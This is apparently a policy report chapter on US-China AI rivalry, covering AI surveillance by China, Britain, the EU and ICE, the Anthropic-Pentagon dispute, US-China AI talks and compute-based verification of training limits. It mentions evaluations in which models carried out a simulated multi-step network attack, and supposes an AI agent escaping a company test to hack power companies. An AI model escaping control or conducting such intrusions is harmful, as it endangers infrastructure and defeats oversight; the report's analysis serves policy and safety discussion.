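A lead of a few months helps most in security. UK AISI and CAISI tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models got through 28.5 steps on average and completed the whole attack in six and seven out of ten attempts. K3 averaged only 17 steps, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. An ability once limited to a few closed models was therefore about to become available to anyone who downloaded K3's weights. The test network had deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending it, so the result doesn't mean that K3 could break into a well-run bank.

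The American lead gave defenders some time to find and fix weaknesses before this happened. A browser company can use that time well because it can send an update to all its users within days. A hospital or a water company with old equipment may need much longer than six months. The British institute warned that open models' growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

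Even a temporary lead in AI could have lasting effects. An intelligence agency with better AI could break into a rival's networks and stay hidden there after the rival had caught up. A short lead would be less useful to an army, because approving a new model for classified work and building weapons around it takes a long time.

The company with the best model can charge high prices for work that other models can't yet do, but it has to keep improving because a cheaper model will do the same work within a year. Scientists with the best model may be the first to prove a theorem or design a drug, although once they publish a proof, everyone can use it.

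With a six-month lead, the United States could not stop working on AI for a year and still be ahead, or count on China being unable to respond to a new weapon. The lead would become more valuable if progress sped up, but the United States would still have to use its better models before China matched them.

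## How state uses of AI in China and the West compare

How much a lead in AI matters depends partly on what the leading government does with it. Police in London and immigration officers in the United States scan faces, as the authorities in China do, and hospitals in China use AI to find tumours. These examples contradict the assumption, held by many people who want the West to stay ahead, that China uses AI to control its population while Western governments use it to serve theirs.

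Governments rarely admit to bad purposes, so it helps to compare things outsiders can check: what the law forbids, whether independent courts enforce it, whether journalists can investigate, whether a company can refuse to take part, and what people can do if a system harms them.

### Police, courts and prisons in China

Many Chinese cities feed video from their cameras into a "city brain", a platform that combines it with other data and alerts officials to problems. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. It may have developed from a police system that had more than 700,000 sensors and covered 3,400 residential communities. Officials ordered software for one part of the district that would spot illegally parked cars and also raise an alarm when crowds gathered. A police newspaper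 reported in 2020 that a similar system in Hangzhou recognised a fugitive on the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

Since early 2025 many police forces have added language models. Hangzhou connected DeepSeek's R1 to its city brain, and police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said their DeepSeek system could analyse the movements of suspects and vehicles. Prison officials in Fujian province are using DeepSeek to combine inmates' communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments and predict their behaviour.

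In Shanghai, police, prosecutors and courts share a system built by iFlytek. It checks evidence for gaps, which could protect an innocent defendant. But it also estimates how dangerous a suspect is, to help officials decide on arrests and suspended sentences. Two academics with inside access found that decisions about arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but not how accurate it was or what data it was trained on. American courts have used similar risk scores, and one tool, COMPAS, showed serious racial disparities.

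Much of this evidence comes from procurement documents, state media and companies' advertising, which are better evidence of what officials want than of whether the systems work. A county police force, for example, had an obvious reason to announce in February 2025 that it was using DeepSeek, which had just become famous. Ryan and colleagues think the use of generative AI in city brains is still at a fairly early stage. They chose to study the areas that reveal most about political control, so their work can't show what share of Chinese AI serves that purpose.

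### Xinjiang

China's harshest known use of surveillance technology is in Xinjiang, the western region where most Uyghurs live. Police there have used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which collects data about residents and flags people it rates as suspicious. According to SecurityWeek, the data come from facial recognition cameras, devices that detect nearby phones, police checkpoints, bank records and home visits.

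Human Rights Watch (2019) obtained the app that connects officers to this platform and, with a security company in Berlin, worked out from its code what the police were looking for. Much of it was legal behaviour, such as avoiding the neighbours, often using the back door or consuming an unusual amount of electricity. Officers investigated the people the platform flagged, and the authorities sent some of them to political education camps, as Human Rights Watch first reported in 2018. Early versions of the platform wrongly labelled some people as high risk, but police had orders to follow it without question.

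The investigation ended in February 2019, and the Chinese government said later that year that everyone in the camps had "graduated", so the findings are not good evidence of how the platform works now. But they do show that mass repression requires little advanced AI. Checking whether a household uses too much electricity takes only a meter reading and a simple rule. The platform was dangerous because the state had collected so much data and could detain people without trial, so less advanced software would not have protected them.

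### Censorship and social credit

AI now does much of the censoring on the Chinese internet. Automated systems scan posts, flag possible violations and delete banned material within seconds. Ryan and colleagues studied more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still need people for cultural and political judgements. Chinese law requires companies to police their users, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built censorship software, which they also sell to smaller firms.

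Language models could help Chinese censors monitor speakers of Uyghur and Tibetan, which they have found hard to do. Commercial Chinese models don't handle these languages well enough, and companies have little reason to improve them for so few customers. The state is therefore funding models that can process text, video and audio in these languages, and officials say openly that the purpose is monitoring and control.

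China's social credit system is less powerful than its reputation suggests. Feldstein (2019) described it in *We Need to Get Smart About How Governments Use AI* as a set of scores, built from big data, that would monitor and rate people's behaviour. China has never introduced a national score of this kind, though many Westerners came to believe that every Chinese citizen had one. The system consists mainly of government records on companies and individuals, and blacklists of those who break particular laws or court orders. Some cities have tried giving residents points, but these schemes often had little effect on people's lives.

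The best-known blacklist covers people who fail to obey a court judgment, usually by not paying a debt they could afford. They cannot take flights or high-speed trains, and by the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets. Blacklisting can be political, since a journalist who loses a defamation case may be listed. But the blacklist relies on court records and identity numbers and needs hardly any AI.

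### Tumours, traffic and health codes

China also uses AI for ordinary purposes. It has many industrial robots and driverless taxis, and its hospitals have been quick to try AI. In *Nature Medicine* in 2023, Cao and colleagues described a model from Alibaba and Chinese hospitals that detects pancreatic cancer in routine CT scans, where doctors can easily miss it. In a test on 20,530 patients, it found about 93 percent of the cancers and gave a false alarm for about one in a thousand patients without the cancer.

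In Chinese cities, the same equipment often serves both public services and policing. Hangzhou's city brain began in 2016 as a way to manage traffic lights, and the police now use it too. Ryan and colleagues think Chinese smart cities differ from most foreign ones because the Chinese platforms connect public services directly to police command systems.

Officials can also misuse a system they introduced for a good reason. During the pandemic, Chinese people needed a green health code on their phones to travel or enter buildings. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes red for more than 1,300 customers of failing rural banks, many of whom had planned to protest about their frozen savings. After a public outcry, the city punished five officials.

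Surveillance is probably not the main use of AI in China, given how much of the country's industry, health care and consumer software now uses AI, although it may well be the use that matters most to the Communist Party. No one has published a breakdown of Chinese AI uses by spending or by number of people affected that could show which use is largest.

### Facial recognition in Britain

London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition, usually from vans. Cameras scan people walking past, and software compares the faces with a watchlist. When a face matches, officers decide whether to stop the person. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of everyone else.

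The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests using live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, according to its report *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). It scanned more than three million faces and reported a false alert rate of 0.0003 percent, or about ten people. That rate overstates the technology's accuracy, because most of the people scanned were not on a watchlist. The share of alerts that were false is a better measure, but it was also low, at about 1 percent at most, given 962 arrests and about ten false alerts.

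Eight of the ten false alerts involved black people. The force said the imbalance was not statistically significant because the sample was so small (BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*). Whether that is right depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If half were, chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided about 5 percent of the time, but if only a fifth were, it would almost never do so.

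Police have also tried fixed cameras on lampposts in Croydon, in south London. In six months, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force planned to put similar cameras in the West End by the end of 2026. Crime in Croydon fell by 10.5 percent from the year before, but without a comparison area this doesn't show that the cameras caused the drop.

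The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* that police treat millions of innocent people as suspects, and that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Watchlists can include people police want to check on. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking their conditions.

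The UK Parliament has never passed a law specifically about live facial recognition. In November 2026 the government promised one, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The law would let police use the technology only in places where they believe wanted people could be, and an independent watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The government is also tripling the number of live facial recognition vans, so police will use the technology much more.

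### The European Union's partial ban

The EU's AI Act has banned some of these practices since February 2025. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except to:

- look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- find suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

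A judge or an independent authority has to approve each use in advance, but in an emergency, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. In either case, their own country must have passed a law allowing the use.

The Act also bans collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet to build a recognition database, predicting from someone's personality or profile alone that they will commit a crime, and using biometric data to infer a person's race or political opinions. It also bans harmful forms of social scoring.

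The EU's AI Act still lets police run recorded video through facial recognition, under looser rules than for live video, and it does not cover national security. In March 2025, a month after the Act's bans took effect, Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including the Budapest Pride march. Legal experts argued that this broke the Act, but the Hungarian law shows that an elected government in the EU can also want to use the technology against a peaceful demonstration.

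### American immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, has some of the most aggressive AI tools in the West. Its officers can scan someone's face with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which searches government databases of more than 1.2 billion face images. They have used it on suspected undocumented immigrants and on American protesters, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* notes that the news site 404 Media documented a case in which the app misidentified someone.

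Another tool, ELITE, built by the software company Palantir, helps officers decide where to look. It maps possible targets, compiles a file on each and scores how likely their address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the health department. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) reports that officers have testified that they also use ELITE to find "target rich" areas.

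The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, describes ELITE as a tool for standardising addresses. It has therefore classed ELITE as not "high impact", so the stricter federal rules on risky AI don't apply. If ICE uses the map to choose neighbourhoods for raids, that classification is very hard to defend. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues also ask whether ICE broke a law that requires agencies to notify people when matching their data and to let them correct errors. They found no sign that anyone had received such a notice, but it is unclear from the public record whether the law applies to ELITE.

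The data are increasingly used beyond their original purpose. *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026) reports that ICE has analysed voter records on a large scale and planned to move them into ELITE. A letter from the Office of Rep. Goldman (2026) describes a video in which an ICE officer tells someone he will add them to a "nice little database" and that they are now a "domestic terrorist". As Homeland Security secretary, Kristi Noem denied to Congress that the department was building a database of protesters.

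### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An American company can refuse to help its government with surveillance, but refusing can be expensive. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, then asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

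After talks failed, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said on February 27, 2026 that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the US government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its refusal (Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026)). She found that officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" and had no good reason to think it would sabotage its own model.

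On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed because she did not think a company became a supply-chain risk under this law by openly enforcing limits on its product, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

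Both rulings stand, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling bars the wider punishment. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

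The military kept using AI to choose targets during the dispute. In the war on Iran that began on February 28, Palantir's Maven system, which reportedly ran Claude, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so it is not established that AI caused the attack.

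### Who sells surveillance AI

China is the world's largest exporter of surveillance AI, according to Ryan and colleagues. By 2019 its companies had sold facial recognition or related systems to governments including Ecuador, Bolivia, Peru and Zimbabwe. Feldstein thought Beijing wanted other countries to adopt its model of government and depend on its technology, though many buyers may have just wanted cheap cameras.

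Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found surveillance AI in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies had supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. Fifty-one percent of advanced democracies had such systems, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. But the paper's index recorded only which countries had the technology, not how much they used it or against whom, and rich countries are more likely to have any new technology. Feldstein's 2022 update of the index found surveillance AI in 97 of 179 countries.

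*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition from China, especially in years when they had unrest at home. Their imports from the United States showed no such pattern. This suggests that Chinese exports do more than American ones to help governments control protest, though it doesn't show that the Chinese government intended this.

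Western companies have also sold to repressive governments, including China's. In 2020 Amnesty International reported that companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold Chinese customers surveillance technology, including a facial recognition system for the Shanghai police. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that American companies, including IBM, had helped design and build China's police surveillance systems over many years. Some of the Chinese system began as Western products, so the contrast between Chinese and Western technology is weaker than it looks.

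### Laws, courts and remedies compared

China's 2021 privacy law and its 2025 rules on facial recognition require companies to have a good reason for using the technology and usually to get people's consent. In some ways these are stricter than federal law in the US, which has no general privacy act. But they leave the police largely free to use cameras for public security. The EU has the clearest limits on police use of facial recognition, the UK is still writing its law, and ICE works under general privacy rules that its own department interprets.

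Western governments can lose court cases over their use of AI. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that police use of facial recognition in South Wales was unlawful because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The London police then wrote stricter rules, which the High Court upheld in April 2026. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the claimants argued only that the rules left officers too much discretion, so the court did not decide whether scanning so many people was proportionate. In China the Party controls the police, the prosecutors and the courts, which acquitted just 418 criminal defendants in 2024.

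Journalists and lawsuits have revealed much of what the public knows about ICE. 404 Media obtained the user guide for ELITE, and court records in Maine showed how ICE's files on people can reach border officers, according to Kimery's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (2026). Federal agencies must also publish lists of their AI systems. Homeland Security's list shows that law enforcement was its most common use of AI in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Chinese authorities publish a surprising amount of information in procurement notices, but a Chinese newspaper could not investigate the Xinjiang platform as Human Rights Watch did.

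Despite Anthropic's troubles, American AI companies are freer than Chinese ones to refuse their government. Anthropic publicly criticised the US government and brought two cases against it, one of which it has won and one of which it is still fighting. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and there is no public example of a Chinese AI company refusing the security services and taking them to court, though some may have refused quietly. But an American company's refusal protects the public only if its competitors also refuse, because the Pentagon can buy a different model.

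In the West, remedies are weaker than the other protections. Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, was one of the claimants in the London case. The cameras had misidentified him as his brother, and officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He got a hearing but lost. In 2022, Britain's privacy regulator fined Clearview AI, an American company that built its database from faces on the internet, and ordered it to delete British people's data. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company was still contesting the decision four years later. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* reports that ICE signed another contract with Clearview in September 2025, during the dispute.

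Chinese people can sometimes win a lawsuit against a company. A law professor, Guo Bing, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that made visitors scan their faces, and in 2021 a court ordered it to delete his data. Higher officials may also punish lower ones after a scandal, as they did over the Zhengzhou health codes. Neither route would have helped a Uyghur whom the police platform had wrongly flagged, because the people running the camps were carrying out state policy.

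### A difference of kind or of degree?

Ryan and colleagues argue that the two systems differ in intent. They write that Western governments have also caused harm with AI, but that in the West "harm results from neglect; in China, it's engineered by design". This describes Xinjiang and a biased risk score in an American court well. It fits ICE poorly, because officers who scan protesters' faces or search for neighbourhoods with many possible deportees do so deliberately.

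People who think state uses of AI in China and the West differ only in degree can point out that both sides use similar cameras and software, sometimes from the same suppliers. Western governments also keep finding new uses for data they collected for other purposes. A new administration can remove safeguards by reclassifying a tool or punishing a company that objects, and it would inherit the existing database.

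The argument that Chinese and Western state uses of AI differ in kind is stronger when it is based on accountability rather than intent. British and American officials may want powers as broad as Chinese officials have, but they have to justify them to judges, journalists and political opponents, and voters can remove their superiors. In China, the Party can overrule anyone who might stop it. One consequence is that no Western government has recently used AI to help detain hundreds of thousands of its own people without trial for legal behaviour.

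However, this protection depends on who a person is. A London commuter can vote, complain to a newspaper and sue. An immigrant whom ICE finds through ELITE cannot vote, may never learn why officers came to their address, and could be deported before a court reviews the case. American practice is closer to Chinese practice for that immigrant than for a citizen, and it will get closer still if agencies ignore the courts.

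## Whether Washington and Beijing can restrain the race

Judges and voters can sometimes stop a Western government from misusing AI at home, but no court has authority over both the United States and China. Each will hold back from building more powerful AI only if it chooses to or if the two agree. Since 2023 their leaders have agreed to talk about AI, to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but not to limit how powerful an AI system either country can build.

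### Human control of nuclear weapons

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American delegation, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks as a way to manage particular risks. Chinese officials saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change.

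Biden and Xi went further when they met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. In separate accounts of the meeting, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China thereby joined the United States, Britain and France, which had already made this promise.

The promise covers only the final decision, so a government can keep it and still let AI analyze satellite images, judge whether an attack has begun and recommend a response. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An officer today might have a few minutes to decide whether to overrule an AI system that had nearly always been right.

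The leaders signed no treaty in Lima, and neither country can inspect the other's command systems. The promise also required little of them, because there was no sign that either government wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But even this promise was hard to get, because Beijing had broken off arms-control talks with Washington only four months earlier over American arms sales to Taiwan.

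### A dialogue and an incident channel

Presidents Trump and Xi took up the subject again in 2026. They met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet in Miami in December, as Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In Beijing, they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

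In September the leaders named the dialogue and added a channel for reporting incidents. The White House published its version in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese version in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
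|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Status** | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House and Chinese government versions are nearly identical except in what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese government kept calling it AI. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the two countries' trade negotiators had already discussed AI a few days before the summit,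 which is probably why both versions mention a "next" exchange.

The September agreement commits each government to one more conversation and to setting up the channel. It sets no deadline for the channel, doesn't define an incident and doesn't require either government to report one. In mid-November officials still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

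The United States and the Soviet Union were much more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. They promised the same if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or interference that could create such a risk.

An AI channel could be useful for a similar reason. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in the CISS article that one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack, and that AI acts so fast that officials would have little time to find out which it was. If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese company and started hacking into American power companies, a quick warning from Beijing, with technical records to support it, could prevent American retaliation.

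But a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident, so a warning without evidence might not help much. A government giving an honest warning would have to learn of the incident from the company, then admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival. The rival would also have to take the call, and China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the American military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

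In September the two countries' militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum isn't specifically about AI, but it might matter more in an emergency, because the armed forces would be the ones preparing to retaliate.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump said after the November meeting that he and Xi had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) is no more specific. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks together and make sure AI "always remains under human control", but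 it mentions no agreement on guardrails.

The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more definite, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

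Bessent also described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would rule out a drone that picks its own target, but the second would hardly restrain anyone, since presidents and generals already decide when to start major operations.

Both governments have defined autonomous weapons in ways that leave themselves plenty of freedom. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, China listed several features of the weapons of concern, including that nobody can intervene at any stage or stop them once they start. Few armies would want such a weapon. The Pentagon's 2023 directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but did not ban autonomous weapons.

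Human involvement can also mean very little in practice. The American military struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours with the help of the Maven system. One officer approving all of them would have had less than 90 seconds for each. Several officers could have shared the work. Still, an agreement that doesn't say how long or how carefully a person must review each target would allow hurried approvals.

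Trump also spoke against regulation at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on the day he met Xi. He said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle it, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Other reports, including Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), have "globalist" instead of "robust". Opposing only "globalist regulation" would leave room for American rules and perhaps for a deal with China alone, but either version rules out the kind of international body that Beijing wants.

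It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. Bessent said on November 10 that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, and that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi did discuss AI there, in an hour-long meeting that also covered Taiwan, trade and Iran. But the Chinese account of the meeting mentions no separate session on AI, and by early December neither government appears to have announced one.

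### China's proposals and the Western response

China wants most rules for AI to come from bodies that include every country, with the United Nations at the centre. Premier Li Qiang presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after Trump published his own plan. Most of its 13 points concern infrastructure, data, technical standards and help for developing countries. One deals with safety and calls for risk assessments, emergency responses and shared information about threats. The plan is not binding and sets no limits on computing power or model capabilities.

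Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. It would coordinate national rules and share the benefits of AI, but he did not describe any power to inspect labs or punish governments. The proposal could help poorer countries that now have little say. It would also give China influence over standards and a place to gather support against American export controls.

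In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, and the United States cast one of the two votes against.

America's European allies voted for the panel, as did China, so the West was divided. But European governments haven't simply adopted China's approach. In September 2024, the EU, Britain and the Biden administration signed a Council of Europe treaty that ties AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. At a summit in Paris five months later, China and the EU endorsed a declaration on inclusive AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain said the declaration wasn't clear enough about global governance and did too little on national security.

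### What inspectors could count

An agreement to limit AI would need to cover something that can be counted. Cold War treaties limited missiles and bombers, which could be counted in satellite photographs. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors also spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory, checking what came out. An AI model is a file that anyone can copy onto a disk, so most proposals rely on counting what developers need to train it.

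Chips are easiest to count where they are made. Because TSMC and two South Korean memory makers dominate production, inspectors at a few sites could record nearly all advanced chips. The inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. Chips already sold are much harder to find. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000.

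Large data centres are hard to hide because they need power lines and cooling equipment. Satellites can show how big a data centre is, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Inspectors would need access to the chips to check training runs. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep enough information to prove how that model was trained. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, an inspector who checked 500 chips would have about a 0.7 percent chance (0.99^500) of missing all 10,000.

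This works only for chips the inspectors know about, and only if nobody has tampered with the records. Both governments would also have to trust the software on the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in chips it had sold to China. Nvidia denied this, but the Chinese government would probably be just as suspicious of a monitoring system designed in California.

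### Better algorithms weaken a limit on chips

If the United States and China banned training runs above 10^26 calculations, inspectors would have a good chance of noticing the electricity used by a prohibited run. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision common in training, and developers might get 40 percent of that in practice. Over 100 days, one chip would do about 3.5 × 10^21 calculations, so a run of 10^26 would take about 29,000 chips. These would use roughly 40 megawatts including cooling, as much as 30,000 American homes.

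But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for a language model of a given quality halves about every eight months, though the true period could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a model that needs C₀ calculations today will need C₀ × 2^(−t/8) after t months:

| Years from now | Calculations for the same ability | H100 chips for 100 days | Power |
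|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 10,000 | 14 MW |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1,300 | 2 MW |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 450 | 0.6 MW |

After four years, a lab could train today's forbidden model in an ordinary office building, using fewer than the roughly 760 chips that trigger the new American rule on remote access. Newer chips would reduce the number further.

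Existing models already show a weakness in limiting training compute. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would have stopped xAI from training Grok 4 but allowed Moonshot to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored about the same on Epoch AI's index. Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, would weaken a limit further.

Negotiators could lower the hardware limit every year, but inspectors would soon have to check universities and hospitals as well as AI companies. A limit might also slow the improvement in algorithms, since researchers need chips to test new ideas. Hardware limits can therefore probably hold back AI development for a few years, but not permanently. That delay might be worthwhile if researchers used it to learn how to control AI. Inspectors also don't have to catch every violation, only those large enough to put the cheater well ahead.

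Present policies make inspection harder to accept. An inspector counting chips in a Chinese data centre could find smuggled ones, and Washington would then know whom to punish. American officials would worry about revealing the layout of American data centres to a country that might want to sabotage them. But exporters now have to find out who uses their chips in foreign data centres, and inspectors could later use the same methods.

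### Fear of losing control, and fear of each other

Optimists think the two governments have a common interest that doesn't depend on friendship. Xi has warned about losing control of AI, and Trump wants to be "very careful" with its bad side. After the May summit, scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. But Xiao thinks sweeping agreements may be unrealistic and wants the two countries to start with smaller steps, such as comparing safety tests, agreeing on terminology and rehearsing what they would do if an AI system failed.

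These steps would not require either country to slow down, and most would not need inspectors. If each government would rather hold back as long as the other does, the steps could also make each more confident about what the other intends. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the relationship more durable (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)).

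Sceptics can point out that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in other countries. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the restrictions among the threats to the détente. Bessent said after the summit that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead. The dialogue he had described earlier that month contained no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

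Beijing has also cut off talks over unrelated disputes. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The AI talks may be especially vulnerable because, according to scholars at Fudan University, they now run mainly through the two countries' trade negotiators. The scholars see this as an advantage, since trade officials meet often. But negotiators who handle both subjects can also give up progress on AI safety to get a better deal on tariffs or chips.

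Xi and Trump discussed AI at their Shenzhen meeting despite the chip restrictions. Xi also met Trump at the airport, the first time he had done so for a foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The sceptics are therefore too pessimistic if they expect every dispute to end the talks.

They have a stronger case when they doubt that the talks will lead to limits on building AI. The two governments have somewhat different fears. Bessent worries about hackers using Chinese models, while China's security minister worries about deepfakes and foreign influence. A government that mainly fears its rival's AI has a reason to build more of its own. It would have a reason to stop only if it feared that its own AI might escape, and so far neither government has acted as if that fear outweighed its fear of the other's AI.

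Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow their communications were. They did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. If the United States and China also took nine years to get from an incident channel to limits, the first limits on AI would come in about 2035.
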